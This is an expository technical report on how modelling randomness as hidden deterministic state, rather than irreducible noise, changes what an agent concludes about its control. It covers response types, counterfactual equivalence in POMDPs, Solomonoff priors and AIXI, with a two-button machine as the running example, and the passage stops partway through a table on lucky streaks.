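# How treating randomness as hidden determinism changes what an agent concludes about its control

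## Two ways to model a random event

An agent needs a world model, an account of how the world responds to its actions. The response is often random, as with a coin toss or a slot machine. A modeller can represent that randomness in two ways. One is to give each outcome a probability without assuming any hidden cause. The other is to assume that some fact the agent cannot see, such as the coin's exact spin, fully determines the outcome, so that the probability measures only the agent's ignorance of that fact. The two kinds of model can make all the same predictions and still differ on what the agent's actions cause. This difference appears in statistics, decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act.

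### Agents, environments and policies

An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, such as a program, a robot or a person. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, and its *environment*, which is everything outside the agent that affects what happens to it, returns an *observation* and a *reward*. The reward is a number that the agent tries to make large over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) combines the observation and reward into a single "percept". Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, counts the reward as part of the observation. This report uses Armstrong's convention because it is shorter, and writes o for both.

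The *history*, h, is the full sequence of actions and observations so far. In noughts and crosses, a player can forget the earlier moves because the board shows everything that matters. In a general environment, the latest observation may leave out something that matters, so the agent's rule for acting must take the whole history as input. This rule, called the agent's *policy*, gives the next action or a probability for each possible action.

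*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines an environment as a map from a history h and an action a to a probability distribution P(o | h, a) over the agent's next observation o. A world model that consists only of these probabilities is an *irreducible-noise model*. Such a model may be perfectly accurate. For a fair coin, it assigns heads a probability of one half and has no further variable that could explain why a particular toss came up tails.

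A *hidden-state model* replaces the distribution with a function:

o = f(h, a, u)

Here u is the hidden state, and the function f is deterministic: the same history, action and hidden state always produce the same observation. All the probability sits in a distribution over u. To recover the ordinary forecast, one adds up the probabilities of every hidden state that would lead to o:

P(o | h, a) = the sum of P(u | h) over all u for which f(h, a, u) = o

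P(u | h) is what the agent should believe about the hidden state u, given its history h. The formula assumes that u can affect the agent's choice only through h.

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) built a reinforcement-learning method on models of this form and illustrated it with a job search. Alice has offers from two companies and takes the one with the larger salary, despite an awkward feeling at the interview. In their model, the hidden state u contains everything relevant about the two companies that she could not see, including working conditions. Her choice and u together determine the outcome through f. Because u is a separate variable, one can hold it fixed and apply f to both choices, which compares the two jobs in the same world. A conditional distribution alone does not allow that comparison, because it gives the range of outcomes for people who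 join each company without linking particular outcomes at one company to particular outcomes at the other.

A modeller can always choose whether to treat a noisy environment as random or as deterministic with a hidden state. Having that choice does not settle whether the hidden state represents anything real, a question on which the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid have long disagreed.

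### Predicting, intervening and asking what would have happened

Hidden-state models are a special case of the *structural causal model*, a tool from the study of causation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model by four parts: background variables U, whose values come from factors outside the model; the variables V that the model is about; a function for each variable in V, which computes its value from its causes and some of the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. The paper's simplest example is a roll of two dice. The dice are the background variables, and an onlooker sees only their sum and their difference, which are both functions of the dice.

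Such a model answers questions of three kinds, which Pearl arranged as a ladder.

*Predicting* starts from an observation. If the onlooker learns that the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference must be zero.

*Intervening* means setting a variable from outside. The modeller replaces the function that normally produces the variable with a constant and leaves everything else alone. For example, if the onlooker reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the chance that the difference is zero stays at 1/6. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y on seeing x, and P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y on bringing x about.

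The difference between the two can reverse a decision. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) describe a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, whose patients' ages are scaled to run evenly from 0 to 1. For one value of the example's free parameter, a patient on treatment 0 recovers if their age is below 0.4, and a patient on treatment 1 recovers only if it is below 0.3. The physicians give treatment 0 to seniors (age above 0.8) and treatment 1 to everyone else. In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovers, while 37.5 per cent of patients on treatment 1 do. But if everyone received the same treatment, 40 per cent would recover on treatment 0 and 30 per cent on treatment 1. The records are misleading because age affects both which treatment patients get and whether they recover. An agent's P(o | h, a) is useful for choosing an action only if it is the interventional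 (*do*) probability.

A *counterfactual* question is about how a past occasion would have turned out if something had been different. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) contrasts such questions with questions about interventions, which are typically about the future. For example, we might ask whether treatment would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that no conceivable experiment samples the answer, since nobody can revive the patient and run the other arm of the trial. Answering requires the values of the background variables on that occasion and a function that determines from them what would have happened under treatment.

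Bareinboim and colleagues also proved that the rungs of the ladder are almost always distinct. For almost every structural causal model, there is another that matches it on every possible experiment but differs on some counterfactual. The exceptions form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one. One exception is a model in which one variable simply copies another. Experiments then determine every counterfactual, because there is no remaining randomness that could be arranged in different ways.

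### A machine with two buttons

As a small example, suppose a machine has two buttons, A and B. In each round, the agent presses one button and receives a reward of 1 or 0. Each button gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the rounds are independent.

The irreducible-noise model of this machine is two numbers: one half for A, one half for B.

For a hidden-state model one might expect to need the circuit diagram. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, show why very little of it matters. However many details u contains, two hidden states that give the same outcome for every action are interchangeable, and the modeller can merge them. What remains is one group for each way of assigning outcomes to actions. With two buttons and two possible payouts there are 2 × 2 = 4 groups; k buttons would give 2 to the power k. Each group is a *response type*. On a given round the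 machine is in one of these four conditions:

- both buttons would pay;
- only A would pay;
- only B would pay;
- neither would pay.

Epidemiologists have long sorted patients the same way. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* traces the scheme to a 1986 paper by Sander Greenland and James Robins, and *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a teaching paper, names the four types. A "doomed" person falls ill with or without the exposure under study, and an "immune" person stays well either way. A person of the "causal" type falls ill only if exposed, and one of the "preventive" type only if unexposed.

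The known odds limit how common each response type can be. Button A pays in the response types "both" and "only A", so their probabilities must add up to 1/2. The same holds for "both" and "only B". Let t be the probability of "both". Then "only A" and "only B" each have probability 1/2 − t, and "neither" has the remaining probability, which is also t. The odds of the two buttons therefore allow any t from 0 to 1/2, and the choice of t fixes the *coupling*, the way the outcomes of different actions go together across response types. Three values of t show the range.

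| Response type | Independent (t = 1/4) | Same (t = 1/2) | Opposite (t = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Only A pays | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Only B pays | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Neither pays | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each machine could be built with coin flips. In the "independent" machine, a separate coin for each button decides whether that button gives a prize. In the "same" machine, one coin decides for both buttons, so either both give a prize in a given round or neither does, and the choice of button makes no difference. In the "opposite" machine, one coin decides which of the two buttons gives the prize.

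An agent that presses one button per round cannot tell these machines apart. Over a million rounds, A and B each pay about half the time in all three machines. No pattern of switching helps, because the agent never sees what the other button would have done in the same round. Armstrong analyzes environments with this structure, in which two actions each lead to one of two equally likely results. In one version chance determines each action's result separately, while in another a single hidden starting state determines both, and no single agent can discover which version it is in.

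The same thing can happen when there are more than two possible outcomes. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, describes a hypothetical drug trial in which health depends on the dose plus a bell-shaped random term. In one model, the random term keeps the same sign at every dose, so a patient who does better than average on a low dose would also do better than average on a high one. In another, the sign flips above the middle dose, so that patient would do worse than average on the high one. Because a bell curve is symmetric, the spread of results at each dose is identical in the two models, and a perfect randomised trial would produce the same data under either. De Lara calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

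Knowledge of the mechanism can narrow the range where data cannot. In Balke and Pearl's example, which concerns whether Bob goes to a party given whether Ann does, someone who is sure Bob is never spiteful can rule out the response type in which he attends only if she stays away. The same reasoning applies to the machine. If an engineer looks inside the case and establishes that "only B" never occurs, which no number of presses could show, then 1/2 − t must be zero, so t is 1/2 and the coupling is the same one.

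An irreducible-noise model has no t. Its two probabilities of one half are compatible with every coupling, so they don't favor the independent one. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) describes response types as a device that serves to "pull out" all the probability from the causal relation and place it on an added variable. The coupling is a property of that variable, so it is undefined until a modeller adds the variable.

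### Three senses of control

Does the agent at the machine control whether it gets paid? "Control" can mean three things here.

*Control over the odds* is the ability to make an outcome more or less likely by choosing one action over another. The average causal effect measures it as the expected payout from pressing B minus the expected payout from pressing A. For the machine, this is 1/2 − 1/2 = 0. If a repair raised B's chance of a payout to 3/4, switching from A to B would add an average of a quarter of a point per round. An agent can calculate this effect from any irreducible-noise model, and every hidden-state model that fits the same data gives the same result.

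*Control over the outcome* is the ability to decide what happens given the actual hidden state. The agent has it in a round when f gives different payouts for A and B at the present u, which happens in the states "only A" and "only B" but not in "both" or "neither". The press therefore determines the payout in every round on the "opposite" machine, in half the rounds on the "independent" machine, and in none on the "same" machine. The share of rounds in which the press determines the payout is the probability of "only B" plus the probability of "only A", whereas the average effect of switching from A to B is the first probability minus the second. A zero average effect can therefore mean that the choice never matters, or that it always matters and the gains and losses cancel. Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example of this ambiguity, in which a trial finds that a treatment has no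 effect on survival, and a patient takes it and dies. The trial doesn't show whether the patient died because of the treatment, in spite of it or regardless of it.

An agent can also determine an outcome without being able to steer it. At the opposite machine, the agent's press determines the payout each time, but the agent still wins only half the time because it does not know where the prize is. If a window in the case showed the coin, the agent could win every round.

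*Control over the hidden state* would go further and let the agent move the prize. A basic hidden-state model excludes this by definition. Buesing and colleagues use their hidden variables to summarise all aspects of the environment that the agent cannot influence, and in a structural causal model the background variables have causes outside the model. To represent an agent that can move the prize, the modeller has to take the prize's position out of u and make it an ordinary variable, with its own function that includes the agent's action as an input. Looking through the window does not give the agent this kind of control, because it changes only what the agent knows about the coin.

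Two agents at the same machine can thus have the same record of payouts and the same forecast for the next press, but draw different conclusions about their control. One has an irreducible-noise model and can conclude from it only that its choice of button doesn't affect the odds. The other has a hidden-state model with the opposite coupling and concludes that it caused each of its past wins and losses. Which of the three kinds of control does an agent believe it has under each model, and when does that belief change what it does?

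## Rewriting a noisy environment as a deterministic one

Each round at the two-button machine has its own chance event and doesn't affect later rounds. Most tasks are longer, and early luck affects what can happen later. Researchers usually model such tasks as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The environment is always in some state, which the agent may not see. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

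Armstrong defines a POMDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a finite set of observations and three probability rules:

- T₀(s) is the probability that the environment starts in state s.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
- O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s.

For a delivery robot, T₀ could represent uncertainty about which floor it starts on, T the chance that its wheels slip, and O the chance that its camera misreads a door number. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses a more common definition, which adds a reward for each state and action and a fixed number of turns, called the *horizon*.

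In a *deterministic* POMDP, the transition function T and the observation function O involve no randomness, though the starting state may still be random. The starting state is the only source of uncertainty, because an agent that knew it could work out everything that would follow from any plan (*Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, 2012). Similarly, in a card game with a shuffled deck, all the chance is in the shuffle, and dealing only reveals an order that already exists. Armstrong proved that any POMDP can be rewritten in this form for any finite number of turns.

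### Drawing every result in advance

The construction moves all the chance to the start. For a task of m turns it goes as follows.

1. Draw a starting state using T₀.
2. For every combination of state, action and turn, use T to draw the state that would come next. For every combination of state and turn, use O to draw the observation the agent would receive. Most of these results will never come into play, since the agent visits few of the states and takes one action per turn.
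3. Write all the results in one list. The new environment's state consists of the old state, this list and a turn counter.
4. From then on, follow fixed rules. When the agent acts, look up the entry for the current state, the action and the coming turn, move to the state written there, and add one to the counter. Read the observation off the list in the same way.

The agent still receives only observations, so it never sees the list. For two rounds at the two-button machine, a list has four entries (A and B in each round), and there are 16 equally likely lists.

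Armstrong calls such a list an "environment policy". An agent's policy fixes what the agent would do in any situation, and the list fixes how the environment would respond. The probability of a list is a product:

P(list) = T₀(the starting state) × the product of T over all its next-state entries × the product of O over all its observation entries

Armstrong's definition multiplies the entries' probabilities, which assumes the independent coupling. The original POMDP does not include this assumption, since T, like any irreducible-noise model, does not specify the coupling.

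### Two kinds of equivalence

Armstrong calls two environments *m-equivalent* if no single agent can tell them apart within m turns. They must have the same actions and observations, and every policy must produce every history with the same probability in both.

*Counterfactual equivalence* is stricter. It considers several agents, each in its own copy of the environment, with one list shared by all the copies, so two agents that take the same action in the same state on the same turn get the same result. Two environments are m-counterfactually equivalent if, for any group of agents with any policies, the joint probability of seeing any given set of histories is the same in both. Since the group may have only one member, counterfactual equivalence implies equivalence.

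Armstrong's three two-action environments, μ, μ' and μ'', show that the converse is false. The two actions are labelled left and right here, and each has two possible results, high and low.

| Environment | What the hidden starting state fixes | Chance that left would give high and right would give low |
|---|---|---|
| μ | Nothing: chance decides after the action | 1/4 |
| μ' | The result of going left | 1/4 |
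| μ'' | Both results, which always match | 0 |

A lone agent gets the high result half the time in all three environments, whether it goes left or right, so the environments are equivalent. Two agents that share a list, one going left and the other right, can get different results in μ and μ', where one of the four equally likely lists gives the first agent high and the second low. In μ'' there are only two lists, and the agents' results match under each. So μ and μ' are counterfactually equivalent, but μ'' is not counterfactually equivalent to either.

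*counterfactuals on pomdp*, a forum note that preceded the paper, defined counterfactuals differently. It used everything the agent eventually saw to update beliefs about the hidden state at the moment of choice, then reran the environment from that state with other actions. This definition also distinguishes μ from μ''. After going right and getting low, the agent concludes that going left would have led to high with probability 1/2 in μ and zero in μ''. But rerunning the environment redraws any chance event that was not already part of the state. Suppose a coin is tossed on turn two, whatever the agent does on turn one. Under the note's definition, the coin might have landed differently if the agent had acted differently on turn one. With a shared list, it would have landed the same way, as long as the agent reached the same state and took the same action there.

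### The size of the rewritten environment

Armstrong's main result, Theorem 7, is that for every environment μ and every finite m there is an environment μ* with deterministic transitions and observations that is m-counterfactually equivalent to μ. The proof pairs each list for μ with the starting state of μ* that contains it. Each list has the same probability as its paired state, and any agent sees the same observations under both, so the joint probabilities match term by term.

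The theorem needs a finite horizon because the list has entries for every turn. An endless task can need uncountably many states, although Armstrong remarks in passing that letting m grow without limit gives a countably infinite number. For example, there are uncountably many endless sequences of fair coin tosses, each with probability zero, and a deterministic environment with countably many starting states could produce only countably many of them under a given policy.

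The construction is very large even over one turn. The environment μ has five states (the start and four results) and two actions, which makes ten state-action pairs. Each list gives one starting state, plus a next state for each pair, so there are 5 × 5¹⁰, or 48,828,125, possible lists. Combining each list with five possible current states and two values of the turn counter gives 488,281,250 states. Eight would be enough, with four hidden starting states (one for each combination of results) and four end states. Nearly all the rest belong to lists with probability zero, such as those in which the task starts in an end state. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a matching count for structural causal models of fully observed environments. The hidden variable in these models has one value for every way of assigning a next state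 to each state-action pair, which here would be 5¹⁰ values per step. Over two turns, μ would have about 477 trillion lists.

A small deterministic version like the one with eight states probably does not exist for every POMDP. Bovy and colleagues explain that planning over a fixed horizon is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs in general but NP-complete for deterministic ones. Roughly, PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. If a computer could quickly turn every POMDP into a deterministic one of similar size, the two classes would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

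One can avoid writing out the table by storing random numbers instead, as Ng and Jordan (2013), in *PEGASUS*, do. Their enlarged state is (s, p₁, p₂, ...), where each p is a random number between 0 and 1. On each turn a fixed function g uses up one number:

(s, p₁, p₂, p₃, ...) → (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, ...)

If an action leads to one state with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, g can return the first when p is at most 1/3 and the second otherwise. Ng and Jordan wanted a better way to search for good policies. They drew a batch of number sequences once and tested every candidate policy on it, so that no policy looked better merely because it had luckier draws. They tried the method on a small test problem and on learning to ride a simulated bicycle.

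Since every action on a given turn uses the same number p, the choice of g also determines the coupling. For example, g produces the "same" two-button machine if both buttons pay when p is at most 1/2, and the "opposite" machine if A pays when p is at most 1/2 and B pays when p is above 1/2. Ng and Jordan leave g to the user, but generally prefer simpler functions because they help the search. Their rewriting is therefore always equivalent to the original environment, but it need not be counterfactually equivalent to Armstrong's.

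### What there is to learn

An agent that knows the rules of a deterministic POMDP has only one thing left to learn about, the starting state. Armstrong uses this to separate learning a fact from bringing one about. Attach a fixed number p_s between 0 and 1 to each starting state s, and after any history h average those numbers according to what the agent should then believe:

P(h) = the sum of p_s × μ*(s₀ = s | h) over all starting states s

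Armstrong calls any quantity of this form a *pure learning process*. For example, in the eight-state version of μ, let p_s be 1 for the starting states in which going left would give high, and 0 for the others. P(h) is then the agent's probability that left would give high. It starts at 1/2. Going left moves it to 1 or 0, and going right doesn't change it.

The probability that the agent ends up with left's high result is 1/2 on average if the agent goes left and zero if it goes right. No set of fixed numbers can produce that pattern. An agent's beliefs about a fact already settled at the start may change with what it observes, but their average over the possible observations must equal its current belief, whichever action it takes. If a quantity's average changes with the action, the agent at least partly causes that quantity.

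Armstrong's Theorem 9, the universality result, shows that counterfactually equivalent deterministic versions of an environment have the same pure learning processes. The proof groups starting states that produce the same history as each other under every deterministic policy. These groups are response types, extended from single actions to whole policies. Counterfactually equivalent versions give each group the same total probability, so one can carry over the numbers assigned to states in one version to another, taking a weighted average where states within a group have different numbers. The version with 488,281,250 states and the version with eight therefore have exactly the same pure learning processes.

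No single agent could distinguish μ'' from μ, but an agent in μ'' that goes right and gets high also learns that left would have given high, so its probability for that rises from 1/2 to 1. No pure learning process in the eight-state version behaves this way. To reach certainty after going left, the process must assign 1 to every starting state in which left gives high and 0 to every other, and the average of those values after going right is still 1/2. Two agents with identical histories can thus disagree about whether they have learned anything about the action they did not take. The same kind of average appears in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), where the agent is uncertain about its own goal.

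### Why ordinary decisions stay the same

None of this affects an agent that simply wants to choose a good policy. Let U(h) be the value the agent places on a complete history h. The value of policy π in environment μ is then

V(π) = the sum of μ(h | π) × U(h) over all complete histories h

If μ* is equivalent to μ, then μ*(h | π) equals μ(h | π) for every history h and every policy π. Each term in the sum is the same, so every policy has the same value in both environments, and an agent would rank the policies the same way. This argument uses only ordinary equivalence, so the coupling makes no difference. An agent that minimises its chance of ruin instead of maximising average value would also make the same choices under both models, because each policy gives the same distribution over histories.

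Suppose that going left gives a reward of 5 when the result is high and 1 when it is low, while going right gives 4 or 0. The average reward is 3 for left and 2 for right in μ, μ' and μ''. An agent should therefore go left whether it believes that chance decides the result after the choice or that a hidden state has already fixed it.

The argument also holds for models that do not describe states. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that is unsure which of several environments it faces, some of which may be random. They prove that one can replace its beliefs with a probability distribution over deterministic environments alone without changing the forecast for any next observation. If the agent values only histories, the same policies remain best.

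### What the argument assumes

The argument rests on five conditions, and every later disagreement between the two kinds of model comes from dropping one of them.

The hidden state must be independent of the policy. Otherwise, switching policies would also change the odds of the starting states, and the two models could assign different values to the switch. An ordinary POMDP meets this condition because the starting state is drawn at random before the agent acts. The hidden variables of Buesing and colleagues also meet it, since replacing the policy doesn't change their distribution. The condition fails if someone sets up the machine based on a prediction of what the agent will do.

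The agent must also be unable to read or alter the hidden state, except in ways the original model already allowed. Ng and Jordan ensure this by letting their rewritten policies depend on s but not on the stored random numbers. Without that restriction, the rewritten environment would have policies with no counterpart in the original. With the payoffs above, an agent that could read the starting state of the eight-state version would go right whenever left would give a low payoff and right a high one, raising its average from 3 to 3.75. In μ'' the same ability would not raise the average, because left gives a higher payoff than right in both starting states.

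The planner also has to average over the hidden state. Bovy and colleagues study planners that instead judge a policy by its worst result across several possible environments. If such a planner treated each response type of the independent two-button machine as a separate environment, it would value every policy at zero, because in one of those environments neither button pays. Yet pressing either button earns 1/2 on average. A planner that assumed the most favourable starting state would overestimate the policies instead. Ng and Jordan average over a sample of starting states rather than all of them, which is safe only if the sample is large enough.

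The goal must be a function of the history. The standard definition of a POMDP attaches rewards to states, which can violate this condition because two models can produce the same histories from different states. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, a forum essay, gives an example of two hypotheses that require different actions but that no observation could distinguish. Its more familiar example is a donor in Dominica who pays to save a life in Africa and may never see the result. Replacing the unseen reward with its expected value given the history restores the condition and preserves the expected utility of every policy, but it does not preserve regret, the agent's shortfall compared with one that knew the true environment from the start.

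Finally, the agent must not ask what would have happened had it acted differently. Suppose it goes left, gets the low result and earns 1. In μ, under Armstrong's independent coupling, going right would have earned 4 with probability 1/2, but in μ'' it would certainly have earned 0. Lally and colleagues give a three-state example in which one transition has an ordinary probability of 0.4. Once the agent has observed a different transition on the same step, the counterfactual probability of the first can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which causal model one assumes.

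## What a universal predictor believes about a coin

The agents in the previous section knew the rules of their environment. An agent that must discover the rules starts with a *prior*, a set of initial weights on the possibilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior broad enough to cover every pattern that a computer can produce. One form of it runs deterministic programs on a tape of random bits, which makes it a hidden-state model. The other form averages over a very large collection of irreducible-noise models.

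### Random bits on the program tape

The basic task is to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. The predictor uses a *monotone Turing machine*, an idealised computer that reads its input and writes its output from left to right and never erases what it has written. A *universal* machine, U, can imitate every other machine of this kind. Its input is a code for the machine to imitate, followed by that machine's own input.

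Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, defines Solomonoff's prior M(x) as the probability that U's output starts with the string x when fair coin flips fill the input tape:

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p that make U's output start with x

A program is minimal if U has read all of it, and nothing further, when U writes the last bit of x. A program's weight is the chance that fair coin flips would produce it, which is 1/1024 for a ten-bit program. To forecast the next bit, the predictor adds a candidate bit to x and divides M of the longer string by M(x).

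All the randomness is on the tape. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the same formula by assuming that the world is a deterministic program but the predictor doesn't know which one. The derivation gives all programs of some great length the same probability. If ten particular bits are enough to produce x, the bits after them can be anything, so one program in 1024 produces x in this way. Adding up all such cases gives M(x). In the notation used earlier for hidden-state models, U is the function f and the tape is the hidden state u.

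### A mixture of probabilistic hypotheses

The other form, due to Leonid Levin, has no tape. It takes a list of probabilistic hypotheses, gives each a positive weight and averages their forecasts:

ξ(x) = the sum of w_ν × ν(x) over all lower semicomputable semimeasures ν

The weights w_ν add to at most 1. Under hypothesis ν, the probability that the sequence starts with x is ν(x). For an ordinary probability distribution, ν(x) equals ν(x0) + ν(x1), because a 0 or a 1 must follow x. A *semimeasure* also allows ν(x) to be larger than that sum. One can read the difference as the probability that the sequence stops after x. A semimeasure is *lower semicomputable* if some program can produce rising estimates that converge on ν(x), even if nobody can tell how close the latest estimate is.

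*Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) explains why Levin chose the odd class of lower semicomputable semimeasures. Solomonoff had studied a mixture of the computable probability distributions, but no program can list exactly those, because no program can determine in general which other programs run forever without producing output. A program can list the lower semicomputable semimeasures, and their mixture also belongs to the class, so it is no harder to approximate than the hypotheses in it.

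### Why the two forms agree about a coin

A fair coin seems to belong only in the mixture, where it is a single entry that gives every n-bit string probability 2^−n. A program that prints one fixed sequence gives that sequence probability 1 and every other sequence probability 0. No weighted combination of such programs can match the coin's probabilities, because a fair coin gives every infinite sequence probability 0.

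One short program solves the problem. Let c be a program of k bits that makes U copy the rest of its input tape to the output. For the output to start with an n-bit string x, the tape must start with c followed by x. The chance of that is

2^−(k + n) = 2^−k × 2^−n

The factor 2^−k is the weight of the coin hypothesis, and 2^−n is the coin's probability for x. If k is 10, every four-bit string, such as 0110, gets 2^−14 from this program. Each observed bit also has the same effect in both forms. It rules out half of the remaining tapes that start with c, and in the mixture it halves the coin's weight by Bayes' rule.

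Other odds need a slightly longer program. To output a 1 with probability 1/3, a program can treat the tape as the binary digits of a number between 0 and 1, read until it is clear whether the number is below 1/3, and output 1 if it is. This takes two tape bits on average. Levin showed more generally that, for every lower semicomputable semimeasure, some monotone machine turns fair coin flips into output distributed according to it.

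The bits on the tape do not have to come from fair coin flips. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proved that random input from any computable source yields the same class of priors, as long as the source gives no single endless sequence a positive probability and the universal machines suit the source. The modeller therefore chooses the odds on the tape, and a predictor's use of M does not show that the world runs on fair coin flips.

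### Which parts are equal and which are only close

Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two constructions define exactly the same set of priors. In one direction the proof is a regrouping. Every program that makes U produce output consists of a code for some machine Tᵢ followed by an input for Tᵢ. Collecting the programs by machine gives

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of the code for Tᵢ) × λᵢ(x) over all machines Tᵢ

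where λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ's output starts with x on random input. By Levin's result the λᵢ include every lower semicomputable semimeasure, so the right-hand side is a universal mixture. For the other direction, Wood and colleagues started from an arbitrary universal mixture and built a universal machine whose Solomonoff prior matches it. The only exception is the empty string, to which M gives probability 1 and every universal mixture gives less.

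This is an equality between sets of priors. Someone who picks a machine and a mixture separately will usually get two different priors. A common choice of weights is 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. With those weights, M and ξ agree only up to a constant factor, meaning that each is at least some fixed fraction of the other on every string.

A constant factor can hide a large disagreement. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that for any given sequence, a suitable choice of two universal machines can make the ratio between its two probabilities as large as one likes. For any two universal priors there are also sequences on which their forecasts never come together. The guarantee that does hold is about typical data. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the sequence, M's forecasts converge to those of μ. Hutter's 2005 paper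 gives Solomonoff's bound for binary sequences, in which the expected squared errors, added up over all time, come to at most

½ × ln 2 × K(μ) + a constant

For a ten-bit coin hypothesis, the first term is about 3.5. Ignoring the constant, the forecast for a fair coin would be off by more than 0.1 in at most about 350 rounds on average, no matter how many times the coin is flipped.

Wood and colleagues also found that a third definition, sometimes used in textbooks, is not equivalent to the other two. It calls a prior universal if it is lower semicomputable and *dominant*, meaning that for each hypothesis ν, the prior gives every x at least some fixed positive fraction of ν(x). Every Solomonoff prior meets this definition, but so do some other priors. Under a Solomonoff prior, some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is always less than M(x) by at least a certain amount.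 Wood and colleagues constructed a dominant prior that gives each value of the first bit a probability of exactly one half. These probabilities sum to 1, which is impossible under a Solomonoff prior. The difference matters little for coins, because the convergence proof uses only dominance.

### Programs that read button presses

AIXI is Hutter's theoretical ideal of an agent that starts with almost no knowledge and learns to earn reward in any computable environment. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines it with programs that read the agent's actions and output its observations and rewards. With rewards counted as part of the observations, the weight of an observation sequence is

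weight of o₁...o_m given a₁...a_m = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q that turn a₁...a_m into o₁...o_m

At each step AIXI discards the programs that do not fit its history. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to step m, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way. It treats its actions purely as inputs, unlike variants that also predict their own actions, such as the joint AIXI of *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

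Hutter argues that AIXI covers noisy environments even though each program q is deterministic, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, which introduced AIXI, defines the agent the same way whether the probabilities represent real chance or ignorance of a deterministic environment.

The two-button machine is an example of what this leaves unresolved. Each of the following programs uses random tape bits to generate a payout of 1 or 0 each round.

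- *Copy* reads one bit and outputs it, whichever button the agent presses.
- *Separate* reads two bits, and outputs the first if the agent presses A and the second if it presses B.
- *Flip* reads one bit, and outputs it unchanged for A and reversed for B.

They produce the "same", "independent" and "opposite" couplings respectively. Suppose the agent presses A, B, B, A and receives 1, 0, 1, 1. The table gives the tape contents that would lead to these results, with a question mark for a bit that could be either 0 or 1.

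| Program | Required tape bits | Share of all tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1/16 |
| Separate | 1?, ?0, ?1, 1? | 16/256 = 1/16 |
| Flip | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1/16 |

The same holds for any n presses and any n payouts. Copy and Flip each need n particular bits, which for Flip are the payouts with those for B reversed. Separate uses 2n bits, but only n of them need particular values. Each program therefore gives every payout sequence the probability 2^−n, whatever the agent presses and however it decides what to press.

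As a result, no data can change the odds between the three programs. If the code for Flip is three bits longer than the code for Copy, Copy starts out 8 times as likely as Flip and is still 8 times as likely after a million rounds. Those odds depend on the universal machine, since one may have a very short code for Copy and another a very short code for Flip. Every theorem above applies to both. In a 2011 article, Hutter gives a general warning that the final weights need not single out the true hypothesis when others make the same predictions, though the predictions will be good.

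AIXI's prior gives some couplings more weight than others, but this doesn't affect AIXI's choice of action, which depends only on the total weight of each payout sequence. In the mixture form the difference disappears, since all three programs correspond to the same hypothesis ν. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) defines a universal prior that merges programs in this way. Its machine has a program code, a separate tape of fair random bits and an input for actions. All programs that give the same probabilities count as one hypothesis, with a weight set by the shortest of them, so an agent with that prior has no beliefs about the coupling.

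### How a lucky streak becomes a belief in control

The agent's choice of button has no effect on its chance of winning under Copy, Separate or Flip. To believe it can improve that chance, the agent must give weight to a hypothesis that makes different predictions. One such hypothesis is the rule "A pays in odd-numbered rounds and B pays in even-numbered rounds". The rule needs no random bits, and an agent that believed the rule would expect to be able to win every round. Suppose the machine is a fair coin, the agent considers only the coin and this rule, and the rule's program is 20 bits longer than the coin's. The rule then starts with odds of 1 to 2^20, or about one in a million.

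A round is a match if the payout agrees with the rule, including when the agent presses the wrong button and wins nothing. A match has probability 1 under the rule and 1/2 under the coin, so each match doubles the odds of the rule over the coin.

| Matches in a row | Odds, rule to coin | Agent's belief in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
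| 25 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

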